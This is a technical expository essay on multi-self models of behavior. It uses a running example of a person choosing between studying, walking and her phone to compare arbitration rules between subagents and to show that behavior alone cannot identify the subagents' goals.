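# How the arbitration rule and the subagents' goals trade off in multi-self models of behavior

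## What a multi-self model contains and what is read off from it

A multi-self model represents one agent as several subagents (also called selves), each with its own goals, and a rule that turns their competing demands into one action. Economists and psychologists use such models for behavior that looks like inner conflict, such as saving and then splurging, or meaning to work and then not doing it. The idea goes back at least to work by May in 1954, which *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) cites in describing the selves as fictitious, a matter of "motivations" or "priorities". Other modelers describe the selves more fully. In *Allocation among multiple selves*, Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2025) model an impulsive sub-self called Hot, a sub-self with different preferences called Cold, and a central executive called Ego that divides the available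 resources between them.

An observer sees only a person's behavior and uses the model to infer the subagents' goals. But one can often change the arbitration rule and the goals together without changing any action, so behavior alone may not determine the goals. A few definitions are needed to study mathematically how often this happens, how serious it is, and what an observer could do about it.

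### Menus, rewards and the rule

A *menu* is the set of options open to the agent in one choice. A *choice function* lists, for every menu, the option the agent takes from it. Where actions follow one another in time, and acting now changes what is possible later, the corresponding record is a *policy*: an action for every state the agent can be in. (Treat each menu as a state and a choice function becomes a simple sort of policy, so most of what follows holds for both.)

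A *subagent* is a part of the modeled agent with its own *reward*, meaning a number that it attaches to each option or outcome. Often only the order of the numbers matters, and then "ranking" is the better word. The *arbitration rule* takes what the subagents want and returns what the agent does. It might add up rewards, hold a vote, or let one subagent go first. In symbols:

$$\text{behavior} = A(R_1, \dots, R_n)$$

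Here $A$ is the arbitration rule, $R_1$ to $R_n$ are the subagents' rewards, and "behavior" means the whole choice function or policy. The observer knows the behavior and wants to infer all or part of the rule and the rewards.

A person with a free hour can study, go for a walk or look at her phone. She walks whenever that option is available, and otherwise chooses the phone over studying. This determines her choices from all four menus with more than one option, and a single ordering accounts for those choices: walk, then phone, then study.

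Her choices also satisfy a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA): if she picks an option from a menu, she also picks it from every smaller menu that still contains it. She picks the walk from the full menu and from both pairs that include it. The pair of study and phone doesn't contain the walk, so IIA doesn't restrict her choice from it. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026), in *Choice via Dual Ownership*, call this condition α. When the observer knows her choice from every menu, those choices fit a single ordering if and only if they satisfy IIA. If they fit a single ordering, IIA holds because the best option on a menu is still the best after others are removed. Conversely, suppose IIA holds, and say that one option beats another if she picks it from the pair. Whatever she picks from a larger menu must then beat everything else on that menu. There can't be a cycle in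 which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, because whichever she picked from all three would lose to one of the others.

If the walker had chosen the phone from the full menu but study from the pair of study and phone, no single ranking would fit her choices. In Bhardwaj and LiCalzi's framework, where each menu has one "owner" whose ranking decides the choice, the two menus must then have different owners. A failure of IIA can therefore be evidence of more than one self. But a person who satisfies IIA may still have several selves. The walker's actual choices are consistent with a single self, and also with several quite different sets of subagents.

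### One reward is already too many unknowns

The difficulty arises even with a single self. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a person with one reward function $R$, which assigns each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. They model how she turns reward into behavior as a *planner* $p$, a function from rewards to policies. The planner contains all of her rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward are *compatible* with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They also assume that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so further observation could not help.

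Their Theorem 1 has two parts. For every policy $\pi$ and every reward, some planner turns that reward into $\pi$. For every planner that can produce $\pi$, some reward makes it do so. The first part holds because one possible planner outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it is given, and the second follows from the definition of "can produce". Behavior therefore places no restriction on the reward unless the observer already knows something about the planner.

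The proof is so short that a reader may object that using a planner that ignores its input is cheating. Armstrong and Mindermann give three examples of such cheating, which they call degenerate pairs (Lemma 6). Each can be illustrated with the walker.

- The *indifferent* pair joins the planner that always returns $\pi$ to a reward of zero everywhere. She wants nothing, and walks because walking is what she does.
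- The *greedy* pair joins a planner that takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward to a reward of 1 for each thing she in fact does and 0 for everything else. She wants precisely her own behavior, down to the last detail, and is perfectly rational.
- The *anti-greedy* pair flips both signs. Each thing she does has a reward of −1, and the planner seeks out the lowest reward. She hates every choice she makes and makes it for that reason.

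Nobody believes the degenerate pairs describe anyone, but Occam's razor, the natural way to exclude them, surprisingly fails to do so when it is applied by choosing the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object's description. Given any compatible pair, a program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward. This adds only a few symbols, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Given the policy, a few more symbols are enough to build each degenerate pair. The complexity of each degenerate pair is therefore within a small constant of the lowest possible for a compatible pair.

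Whether an explanation counts as "small" depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the code "0". Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that expresses the basic operations briefly, as ordinary languages do. They also conjecture, with informal support, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. For instance, a sensible planner would have to contain how far an irrelevant number shifts the price a person will pay for something (the anchoring bias), and why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.

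The mirror-image case requires no conjecture. It reverses the reward in the sensible pair, whatever that pair is, and uses a planner that reverses its input before doing what the sensible planner would have done. The behavior is the same and the program is two sign changes longer, but the person now wants the opposite of everything she wanted under the sensible pair. A preference for short programs can't tell the two pairs apart. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch an argument that the degenerate pairs remain a problem when running time also counts, though for two of the three the planner must be able to read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex rules out these three pairs, but other pairs that divide the complexity differently replace them.

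This is worse than the ambiguity in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the field that infers rewards from behavior. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) divide that ambiguity into a part that doesn't matter and a part that experiments can remove. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) differ only in units and starting point, so it doesn't matter which is "true". Other rewards differ in substance but recommend the same actions in one environment. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose environments freely needs only a few of them to tell these rewards apart. But their proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally. If the planner is also unknown, each new environment adds new possibilities for how the planner acts as well as new behavior to observe, so testing more environments no longer resolves the ambiguity.

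Suppose a friend takes over the walker's decisions, and this friend knows her policy perfectly but knows nothing about her reward. The friend's *regret* is the gap between the most reward any policy could have brought the walker and the reward the friend's policy brings her. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a bound on regret for agents whose reward signal may be arbitrarily wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt it to show that, whatever policy the friend follows, there is a reward under which the regret is at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward.

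The proof again uses the mirror image of a reward. Let $R$ be the reward with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, and call that gap $D$. If the friend's policy falls short of the best by $x$ under $R$, then it falls short by $D - x$ under $-R$, where best and worst trade places. One of those two numbers is at least $D/2$, and by Theorem 1 the observer can rule out neither reward. With a single choice between walk (+1) and phone (−1), $D$ is 2. A friend who always picks the walk loses nothing if the signs are right and 2 if they are reversed, while a friend who tosses a coin expects to lose 1 either way. This is a worst case, and it gives full weight to a reward that most people would call ridiculous. How much it matters depends on whether the behavior itself gives the observer any reason to call that reward ridiculous.

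### What changes when there are several rewards

Formally, the arbitration rule is part of the planner. A planner turns a reward into a policy, and an arbitration rule turns a list of rewards into a policy, so the rule does the planner's job if the list is treated as one object. (If the subagents also plan badly, $A$ has to include their mistakes.) Theorem 1 and its proof then carry over, because for any list of rewards, the rule that ignores the list and returns $\pi$ will fit. The mirror image also carries over and now has more versions, because one can flip the sign of a single subagent's reward and have the rule flip it back. With $n$ subagents there are $2^n$ ways to assign the signs, each hardly longer to write down than the original.

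These models are as implausible as the degenerate pairs, and a ban on implausible planners would rule out both. The multi-self case is harder because it also has rival models that are plausible.

Bhardwaj and LiCalzi give the example of a person with a rapid self, which settles simple choices between two options, and a contemplative self, which takes over when the menu is larger. Suppose the walker has these two selves. Her rapid self ranks the walk first, then the phone, then studying. Her contemplative self also ranks the walk first, but puts studying ahead of the phone. The rapid self decides on each of the three pairs, and the contemplative self decides on the full menu, where it picks the walk. All four choices match what she was observed to do. Each subagent picks the option it ranks highest, and many people would recognize the rule that switches between them in themselves. Yet this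 model includes a self that prefers studying to the phone, which the model with one ordering does not.

Bhardwaj and LiCalzi prove that when a rule gives every pair of options to the same self, the choices from those pairs completely determine that self's ranking. The other self's ranking is constrained only where choices from its larger menus contradict the choices from pairs. The walker's choice from the full menu contradicts none of them, so her contemplative self could have any of the six possible rankings of the three options. However, it can decide the full menu only if it ranks the walk first. Under the four rankings that don't, it would never decide anything, which is odd but not incoherent. For models with several rankings, they write, "we should not expect a unique representation".

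Her behavior doesn't support the simpler model, with one ordering, over the alternative. The simpler model may be a reasonable working assumption, but it is still an assumption about her psychology. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" when they concern what counts as a goal or a mistake and observation can't supply them.

In a multi-self model, unlike one with a single reward, what a part does under a rule may also be a poor guide to what it would do alone. In Liu and colleagues' model, Ego cares only about the payoffs of Hot and Cold. In equilibrium, for standard preferences over what they consume together, Ego's division of resources leaves neither sub-self able to reach its favorite affordable bundle, and each picks a *more* extreme bundle than it would if it controlled all the resources. Someone who watched Cold spend its share and assumed it would spend all the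 resources the same way would think Cold more one-sided than it is. Inferring the parts' goals from their behavior therefore requires knowing the rule. This inference produces a list of values, one for each part, and an error about the rule can affect all of them.

### What one wants the model for

Whether this matters depends on the question. The same model can be used to predict what the walker will do tomorrow, to infer whether part of her wants to study, or to judge whether she would be better off if her flatmate hid the phone. Some of these answers are more reliable than others.

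The ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting choices from the same four menus, because both models give the same four choices. A list of those choices would work as well as either model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) makes the corresponding distinction in econometrics between "reduced-form" work, which summarizes what people do, and "structural" work, which tries to recover the preferences behind it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes a similar distinction, accepting wrong preferences when the goal is to imitate a demonstrator and they help the imitation, but not when the goal is to understand the demonstrator.

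The two models can disagree once the menus change, though. Suppose we add a nap, which every self in both models ranks last, and offer her study, phone or nap. She takes the phone if she has one ordering, but studies if her contemplative self handles the larger menus. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove a related result about an agent's beliefs. In their example, a system chooses treatments for patients, and an observer knows the effects of every treatment in the original population. Two internal models of the disease fit all of those data but recommend opposite treatments once a second drug holds the patients' blood pressure at a set level. Behavior in the old setting can narrow down behavior in the new one, sometimes enough to rule out a decision, but in this example it doesn't rule out either treatment.

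This is awkward because people most want to use inferred preferences in new settings. Rawat and Rust give the example of the Danish tax on new cars, which had been so high for so long that past data contained little variation to extrapolate from. To predict the effects of a lower tax, economists had to estimate car owners' preferences and compute the effects from those.

The two models differ about the goals of individual parts even without a new menu. Given identical evidence, only one of them includes a part of the walker that wants to study more than it wants the phone.

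The same problem arises in judging what is good for the whole person, along with a further one. Green and Hojman, in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, explain choices as a compromise among conflicting preferences that a person holds at once. Since more than one set of preferences usually fits, they characterize all the sets that do and compute bounds on how much better or worse off a change leaves her. But even an observer who had the right list of rewards and the right arbitration rule would know only whose demand prevails, because the rule is not meant to settle whose demand *ought* to count. Suppose the flatmate hides the phone on an evening when it is too wet to walk, and the walker studies. If she has one ordering, she has lost the thing she preferred. If she has two selves, the rapid one has lost and the contemplative one has got what it would have chosen, so whether hiding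 the phone was good for her overall depends on how much each self should count.

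## Writing down the rule that combines the subagents

The effect of an arbitration rule is easiest to see when the subagents stay the same and only the rule changes. Suppose the walker has two selves: a *planner* that cares about her exam and a *comfort-seeker* that cares about how the next hour feels. (This planner is a subagent with goals of its own, not a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.) Their rewards are:

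| | Study | Walk | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Comfort-seeker | 0 | 5 | 7 |

The walk is neither self's favorite, but neither would mind it much. Whether she takes it depends on the rule.

### Sums and bids

A *weighted sum* multiplies each subagent's reward by a weight, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total:

$$\text{choose the option } a \text{ with the largest } \; w_1R_1(a) + \dots + w_nR_n(a)$$

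With all weights equal to 1, the totals are 6 for studying, 10 for walking and 7 for the phone, so she walks. She still walks if either other option is removed, and if walking is removed, she picks the phone over studying, 7 to 6. Earlier, a single ordering explained these same four choices.

The weights are the rule's settings. If the planner has a share $w$ of the total weight and the comfort-seeker has the rest, studying scores $6w$, the phone scores $7(1-w)$, and the walk scores 5 whatever $w$ is. She chooses the walk from the full menu for any $w$ between 2/7 and 5/6. Her choice of the phone over studying lowers the upper limit to 7/13. Even an observer who knows both selves' rewards exactly can therefore only tell from these choices that $w$ is between 2/7 and 7/13.

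Summing the subagents' rewards requires a common unit, because after weighting, a point of the planner's reward counts the same as a point of the comfort-seeker's. The rewards don't need a common zero, because adding 100 to all of the planner's rewards raises every total by the same amount and so doesn't change which option has the highest total.

In *bidding*, the subagents compete for the right to choose. In a simple version, each subagent bids its *stake*, the gap in value between its best and worst options on the menu, and the highest bidder gets its favorite. The planner bids 6 and the comfort-seeker bids 7, so the walker picks up her phone. The auction uses the same numbers as the sum, in the same common unit, but leaves out how much the loser would have liked the walk.

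The auction also violates IIA, because adding an option can change which of the existing options she picks. When only the walk and the phone are available, the planner has 5 at stake and the comfort-seeker only 2, so she walks. When studying is also available, the comfort-seeker's stake rises to 7, because studying is its worst option, and she picks the phone instead. Even an option that neither subagent would choose can change the outcome. If a nap is added, worth −3 to the planner and −1 to the comfort-seeker, the stakes become 9 and 8, so the planner wins and she studies.

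Bids can also measure urgency. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, use an auction for systems whose objectives come and go while they run, and each bid reflects how urgent the current state is for that objective. Whatever the bid measures, the modeler has to say whether subagents bid honestly. The simple auction doesn't penalize the comfort-seeker for bidding high, so a self that could exaggerate its bid would benefit from doing so.

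### Priorities, turns, votes and bargains

*Dominance* is a fixed priority order. The first subagent picks its favorite option, and the next chooses only if the first has several tied favorites. If the planner comes first, the walker studies, and if the comfort-seeker comes first, she is on her phone. The basic rule needs only rankings, and its only setting is the order. Some versions add a tolerance for how close two options must be to count as tied, which requires numbers from the subagents that come first. If the planner comes first and treats a difference of 1 as a tie, it accepts either studying or walking, and the comfort-seeker chooses walking.

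*Context switching* lets different subagents decide in different circumstances. If the planner is in charge at the library and the comfort-seeker on the sofa, she studies in one place and scrolls in the other. In Bhardwaj and LiCalzi's example, the size of the menu determines whether the rapid or the contemplative self decides. The rule uses only the favorite option of whoever is in charge, but the modeler must specify which subagent that is in every context. A modeler who does so after seeing the behavior can explain a great deal.

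Voting is an awkward way to combine two subagents. List's *Social Choice Theory* defines a voting rule as a table that assigns a decision to each combination of votes. Two voters choosing between two options can vote in four combinations, and each can result in either option or a tie, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible rules. Under one of them, *majority rule*, two voters who disagree always tie. Giving one voter more weight breaks the tie, but then that voter wins every disagreement, so the rule amounts to dominance.

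Majority voting among three subagents can produce a cycle, which is worse than a tie. Suppose the first subagent prefers studying to walking and walking to using the phone. The second ranks the options walk, phone, study, and the third ranks them phone, study, walk. Two of the three then prefer studying to walking, two prefer walking to the phone, and two prefer the phone to studying. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century. If the subagents vote on one pair and then vote between the winner and the remaining option, the remaining option always wins, so the order of the votes is another parameter of the model.

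The *Borda count* gives an option points according to its place in each ranking. With three options, the places are worth 2, 1 and 0 points. For the walker's two selves, studying gets 2 + 0, walking 1 + 1 and the phone 0 + 2, so all three tie and the tie-breaking rule determines the prediction. If a modeler's software breaks ties alphabetically, the model will predict that she picks up her phone, and someone reading the formula wouldn't know why. Adding an option can change the result here too. Suppose she could also tidy her desk, which the planner ranks just above the phone and the comfort-seeker just above studying. The places are now worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the walk wins outright with 4 points while nothing else gets more than 3, even though neither self has changed its ranking of the original options.

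*Nash bargaining*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed for two people negotiating a deal, starts from a *disagreement point*: what each side gets if they fail to agree. Among the options that leave neither side worse off than that, the rule picks the one with the largest product of gains:

$$\text{choose the option } a \text{ with the largest } \; (R_1(a) - d_1)(R_2(a) - d_2)$$

If both selves get 0 when they disagree, the products are 0 for studying, 25 for walking and 0 for the phone, so she walks. This result depends on the disagreement point $d$. If she scrolls on her phone whenever she can't decide, $d$ is (0, 7). No other option gives the comfort-seeker as much as 7, so she ends up on her phone.

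### A committee in which every member has a veto

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. A single reward can't describe this agent, because it would swap for whichever pizza had the higher reward, and would be willing to swap in either direction if the rewards were equal. Its behavior fits a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and the agent makes a change only if neither member loses by it. This rule uses only the members' rankings of the options, but it also requires a status quo to compare each change against.

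Switching between any of the walker's three options makes one of her selves worse off, so under this rule she keeps doing whatever she is already doing. If she is napping, however, all three options are better for both selves, and the rule allows any of them. A commenter on the essay asked what the pizza agent does when it has neither pizza and must pick one. Wentworth replied that the preferences don't determine the choice, which depends on the system's internal structure. A model with a veto rule therefore needs another rule for such cases.

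Wentworth uses committees because they aren't wasteful. An agent whose preferences run in a cycle can pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started, whereas one that only refuses some trades can't be exploited in this way. He argues that committees can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, and that when the number of options is finite, so is the number of members needed. (The smallest number needed is the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas.) Markets work similarly, since every trader can refuse a trade. Wentworth takes this as theoretical support for the idea that people contain many negotiating subagents.

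This is rather weak support, because the result depends mostly on the veto. Another commenter made this point by keeping the two pizza lovers and changing how they interact. If each can sabotage the other when it doesn't get its way, an agent that starts with pepperoni ends up with plain cheese, and nobody is better off. Wentworth agreed that how the subagents interact matters more than the subagents themselves.

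"Unanimity" is an incomplete description of a rule until the modeler says how far ahead the members look and whether they can make deals. Suppose the walker is on her phone (0, 7) and considers strolling round the block, worth (4, 6). The comfort-seeker vetoes the stroll because its score would fall from 7 to 6. But the stroll would take her past a friend's house, where stopping for tea is worth (5, 8), better for both selves than staying on the phone. A committee that looks only one step ahead would miss this and stay home. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth later took up the argument that subagents would make contracts with each other, and that these would fill the gaps in the committee's preferences until it behaved like a single agent with one reward. A commenter objected that the essay had considered only the shortsighted version of the veto.

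The table below gives the choices from all four menus under each rule, with the walker's rewards unchanged.

| Rule | Needs from each subagent | All three options | Study or walk | Walk or phone | Study or phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | Numbers in a common unit | Walk | Walk | Walk | Phone |
| Largest stake | Numbers in a common unit | Phone | Walk | Walk | Phone |
| Planner dominates | A ranking | Study | Study | Walk | Study |
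| Comfort-seeker dominates | A ranking | Phone | Walk | Phone | Phone |
| Switching | Its favorite option | Study or phone, by context | Either, by context | Either, by context | Either, by context |
| Borda count | A ranking | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Nash bargaining from (0, 0) | Numbers with a meaningful zero | Walk | Walk | Walk | Tie |
| Veto | A ranking | Whatever she is already doing | Same | Same | Same |

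The sum and the auction lead to different choices only on the full menu, so an observer who had seen her choose only from pairs of options couldn't tell them apart.

### When one action leads to another

Real choices have consequences for later choices, and a subagent has to take these into account. The usual tool is a *Q-value*. Subagent $i$'s Q-value, $Q_i(x, a)$, is the total reward it expects from now on if the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$, usually with later rewards counting for less. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose an agent in which each subagent learns its own Q-values from its own reward and reports them to an arbiter. The arbiter adds up the reports and picks the action with the highest total:

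$$\text{choose the action } a \text{ with the largest } \; Q_1(x,a) + \dots + Q_n(x,a)$$

This is the equal-weight sum again, applied to forecasts. But a forecast depends on who will be making the decisions later, and there are two standard ways to learn one. After an action brings subagent $i$ a reward $r_i$ and leads to a new state $y$, the subagent moves its estimate toward one of these targets:

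$$\text{Sarsa: } \; r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(y, b) \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } \; r_i + \gamma \max_{b'} Q_i(y, b')$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward and $b$ is the action that the whole agent takes next. A subagent using Sarsa learns the future reward it will get given how the whole agent behaves, while one using Q-learning assumes that from the next step on, the agent will always take the action that subagent values most.

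Suppose the walker can either walk now, for (5, 5), or go to a café. The trip itself is worth nothing to either self. By the time she arrives, it will be too dark to walk, and she will either study, for (6, 0), or look at her phone, for (0, 7). If both selves use Q-learning without discounting, the planner expects 6 from the café because it expects to study there, and the comfort-seeker expects 7 because it expects to be on the phone. Each forecast seems sensible on its own, but they can't both come true. The arbiter still adds them to get 13, which is more than the 10 for walking, and sends her to the café. Once there, she looks at her phone because it is worth 7 in total and studying is worth 6, so she ends up with 7 instead of the 10 she would have got from walking.

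If the selves use Sarsa, the planner learns that it gets nothing at the café. The reports then add up to 0 + 7, which is less than 10, so she walks. With Sarsa, adding the reports works in general because the subagents all forecast the same future, so the sum of their forecasts is a forecast of the summed reward. Russell and Zimdars report that local Sarsa, unlike local Q-learning, leads to the best policy for the agent as a whole.

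The rewards and the rule aren't enough to infer someone's values, because behavior also depends on what her selves believe about who will be in charge later. The walker who sets out for the café and ends up scrolling differs from the walker who goes for a walk only in these beliefs. Both have the same goals and the same arbiter adding up reports. An observer who left the beliefs out of the model might conclude that the first walker likes cafés.

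An arbiter can also let one subagent win outright. Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, describes a scheme in which selfish subagents compete for control. In each state every subagent proposes its favorite action with a certain strength, $W_i(x)$, and the strongest proposal goes ahead. The losers then compare what they expected from their own proposals with what they got, and adjust their strengths toward the difference:

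$$W_i(x) \;\longrightarrow\; Q_i(x, a_i) - \left(r_i + \gamma \max_{b'} Q_i(y, b')\right)$$

A subagent's strength thus comes to measure how much it loses when the agent does what the current winner wants. The winner does not adjust its own strength. If it did, its strength would sink toward zero, since it loses nothing by getting its way. Another subagent would then overtake it, and the contest would never end.

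*Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) compares bidding what a subagent stands to lose with the simpler rule of bidding the Q-value of its favorite action. In its example, one subagent expects 1.1 from the first of two actions and 1 from the second, while the other expects 0 and 0.9. If they bid the Q-values of their favorite actions, the first subagent wins by 1.1 to 0.9 and the second gets nothing. If they bid what they stand to lose, the second wins by 0.9 to 0.1, and the first gives up only 0.1.

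With the walker's original menu, bidding losses gives the same result as bidding stakes: the comfort-seeker would lose 7 and the planner 6, so she picks the phone. Adding the nap no longer changes the result, since neither self proposes it. But the rule still fails with the café. Its formula contains the same $\max$ as Q-learning, so both selves propose the café, each expecting to be in charge when she gets there.

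W-learning always carries out some subagent's favorite action, so it can never choose the walk from the full menu. An agent that maximizes the sum can choose an action that no subagent would have suggested. But Humphrys expected such an agent to dither between goals, and to play safe even when one subagent faced a loss it could never recover from.

He tested six methods on a simulated house robot that had to clean up dirt, put out fires, follow strangers and keep out of the family's way. A hand-written program with strict priorities scored 8.6 points per 100 steps. Having each subagent bid the value of its favorite action scored 15.3, and a version of W-learning in which the subagents compute their losses directly scored 18.2. He didn't test summing the subagents' values. The scores aren't a clean comparison of the rules, because he also searched for the reward sizes that worked best with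 each bidding scheme. When subagents bid the value of their favorite action, the best sizes he found were 1.00 for putting out a fire and 0.08 for keeping clear of the family. With the W-learning version, they were 0.34 and 0.74. If these numbers were the robot's priorities, putting out fires would rank well above avoiding the family in the first case and below it in the second, even though the task was the same.

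Humphrys explains that the size of a subagent's rewards matters only when it competes with other subagents. A subagent that gets 1 for success and 0 otherwise behaves the same on its own as one that gets 0.1 and 0, but it is stronger in competition because its larger reward means larger losses. Under a bidding rule, then, a big reward may reflect how much power a subagent has rather than how much it cares, and we can't tell which by watching that subagent alone.

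### Why no rule is simply the best one

With so many rules to choose from, a modeler might hope that one is clearly ideal and that people work roughly like that. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued in 2006 that there is no ideal rule once an agent has three or more actions. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, restate their argument, which asks for five properties:

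- The arbiter can handle any set of subagents.
- If every subagent prefers one action, the arbiter picks it.
- How the arbiter compares two actions doesn't depend on a third.
- Multiplying one subagent's numbers by a positive constant doesn't change the choice.
- No subagent always gets its way.

The third property is also called "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA). It limits the information about the subagents that an arbiter may use when comparing two options, which the IIA condition on choices does not do.

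The problem reduces to a theorem about voting. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining two or more people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking satisfies a short list of plausible conditions. Subagents assign numbers to the options rather than just ranking them, but the required properties make the extra information useless. If each subagent's unit and zero are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, the arbiter can't compare the planner's gap between studying and walking with the comfort-seeker's. It could still tell that, for the planner, the walk is much closer to studying than to the phone, but it isn't allowed to consider the phone when it compares studying with walking. That leaves only the rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies to those.

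Every rule in the table has a drawback. The sum depends on units. Multiplying the comfort-seeker's rewards by ten changes the totals to 6 for the desk, 55 for the walk and 70 for the phone, so she chooses the phone instead of the walk. Under the Borda count, the choice between the walk and the phone depends on where the subagents rank the desk. Dominance makes one subagent a dictator. Nash bargaining doesn't depend on units, since the same multiplication raises the walk's score from 25 to 250 and she still walks, but it requires a meaningful zero. Without one, the modeler has to choose an actual outcome as the disagreement point, and every comparison between two options then also depends on how the subagents value that outcome.

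Simpkins and Isbell encountered the problem of units in a simulation of a rabbit on a five-by-five grid, where one subagent looks for food and another avoids a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf-avoider's rewards by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written it, the rabbit that summed Q-values did markedly worse. They solved this with an arbiter that has its own reward and learns which subagent to follow in each state, without using the subagents' numbers. The rabbit with the arbiter did as well after the change as before. But somebody has to write the arbiter's reward, and so decide how food compares with safety. In a model of a person, that reward would be another set of goals to infer.

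These results matter more to someone designing a robot than to someone describing a person. Arrow's conditions are appealing for elections partly because they are fair, but nothing guarantees that a person's subagents have a fair share of influence. As List recounts, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, responds to changes of vote in the right direction, and works for every combination of votes. Treating voters alike is a principle about how citizens *should* count, but applied to subagents it becomes a claim that no part of the person is stronger than another. That may well be false, and some people may even have one subagent that acts as a dictator.

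So a modeler can't defend a rule by showing that it is the only reasonable one. List notes that the economist Amartya Sen responded to Arrow by allowing more information, such as measures of welfare that are comparable between people. A modeler can do the same for subagents, and the parts of one person may be easier to compare than strangers are. But a common unit is a further assumption about the person's psychology, and it needs evidence. A modeler who uses an equal-weight sum because it is easy to compute has assumed that the walker's selves share a unit, that the losing self's interests count, and that the walker is capable of compromise.

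### What a stated model must specify

For someone else to be able to compute the behavior from a multi-self model, and to argue with it, the model must specify:

1. The menus or states it covers, including anything about the context that the rule can depend on, such as the time of day or what the person is already doing.
2. The subagents, and what each attaches reward to: actions, outcomes or whole sequences of events.
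3. Whether those rewards are rankings, numbers on separate scales or numbers on a common scale, and what fixes the unit and the zero.
4. The rule, as a formula or procedure that gives an answer on every menu covered, even where the subagents tie or the status quo is missing.
5. The value of each setting (weights, priority order, tolerance, disagreement point, tie-break), and whether the modeler fixed it beforehand or chose it to fit the behavior.
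6. Whether the subagents report honestly, and whether they can make deals with one another.
7. Whether the arbiter has goals of its own.
8. For actions over time, how much future rewards count and who each subagent thinks will be in control later.

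## Changing the rule and adjusting the goals so that behavior stays the same

A modeler who has specified all of this can still change the rule, or one of its settings, and then adjust the subagents' rewards so that the agent behaves exactly as before. This adjustment is a *compensation* for the change. In the simplest cases, the modeler keeps the same rule and compensates for a change in one of its settings.

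### Weights and rewards in a sum

In a weighted sum, only the product of a subagent's weight and its reward affects behavior. Suppose the modeler doubles the comfort-seeker's rewards from (0, 5, 7) to (0, 10, 14) and halves its weight. Every total stays where it was. (A list of three numbers always gives the values of studying, walking and the phone, in that order.)

The limits of 2/7 and 7/13 on the planner's share of the weight therefore hold only for an observer who knows both selves' rewards. For instance, suppose the planner gets nine-tenths of the weight and the comfort-seeker's rewards are multiplied by nine, to (0, 45, 63). The totals are then 5.4, 9 and 6.3, which are nine-tenths of the old totals, so the walker makes the same four choices. Those choices fit two evenly matched selves with equal weights just as well as they fit a planner that controls nearly everything and a comfort-seeker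 that feels nine times as strongly as before.

The modeler can also move reward from one subagent to another. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each option, add it to the planner's reward and subtract it from the comfort-seeker's. With equal weights, $h$ cancels:

$$(R_1 + h) + (R_2 - h) = R_1 + R_2$$

(With unequal weights, one reward changes by $h/w_1$ and the other by $-h/w_2$.) If $h$ is (−12, −10, 0), the planner's reward becomes (−6, −5, 0) and the comfort-seeker's becomes (12, 15, 7). The totals are still 6, 10 and 7, but the planner now likes studying least, and the comfort-seeker would rather study than look at the phone.

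The planner's reward can be anything. To make it $T$, the modeler sets $h = T - R_1$ and gives the comfort-seeker whatever reward produces the required totals. With $n$ subagents, the modeler can choose $n - 1$ of the rewards freely and then set the last one to produce those totals.

This freedom shrinks a lot if the modeler has independent evidence about one of the two rewards. Suppose we somehow know that the planner's is (6, 5, 0), and we set the comfort-seeker's value for studying at 0 and call its other two values $w$ for the walk and $p$ for the phone. The totals are 6, $5 + w$ and $p$, and the walker's choices require

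$$5 + w > p > 6$$

The comfort-seeker therefore prefers the phone to studying by a wide margin. The condition doesn't determine whether it prefers the phone to the walk, because (0, 5, 7) and (0, 7, 6.5) both satisfy it.

### What Harsanyi's weights mean

Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about the same problem with people in place of subagents. The economist John Harsanyi wanted to justify utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark describe the *aggregation theorem* he published in 1955 in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*. The theorem assumes that each person, and also society, ranks lotteries according to the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory. Under these axioms, each outcome can be given a utility so that the value of a lottery is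 the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. If society is also indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is, then society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

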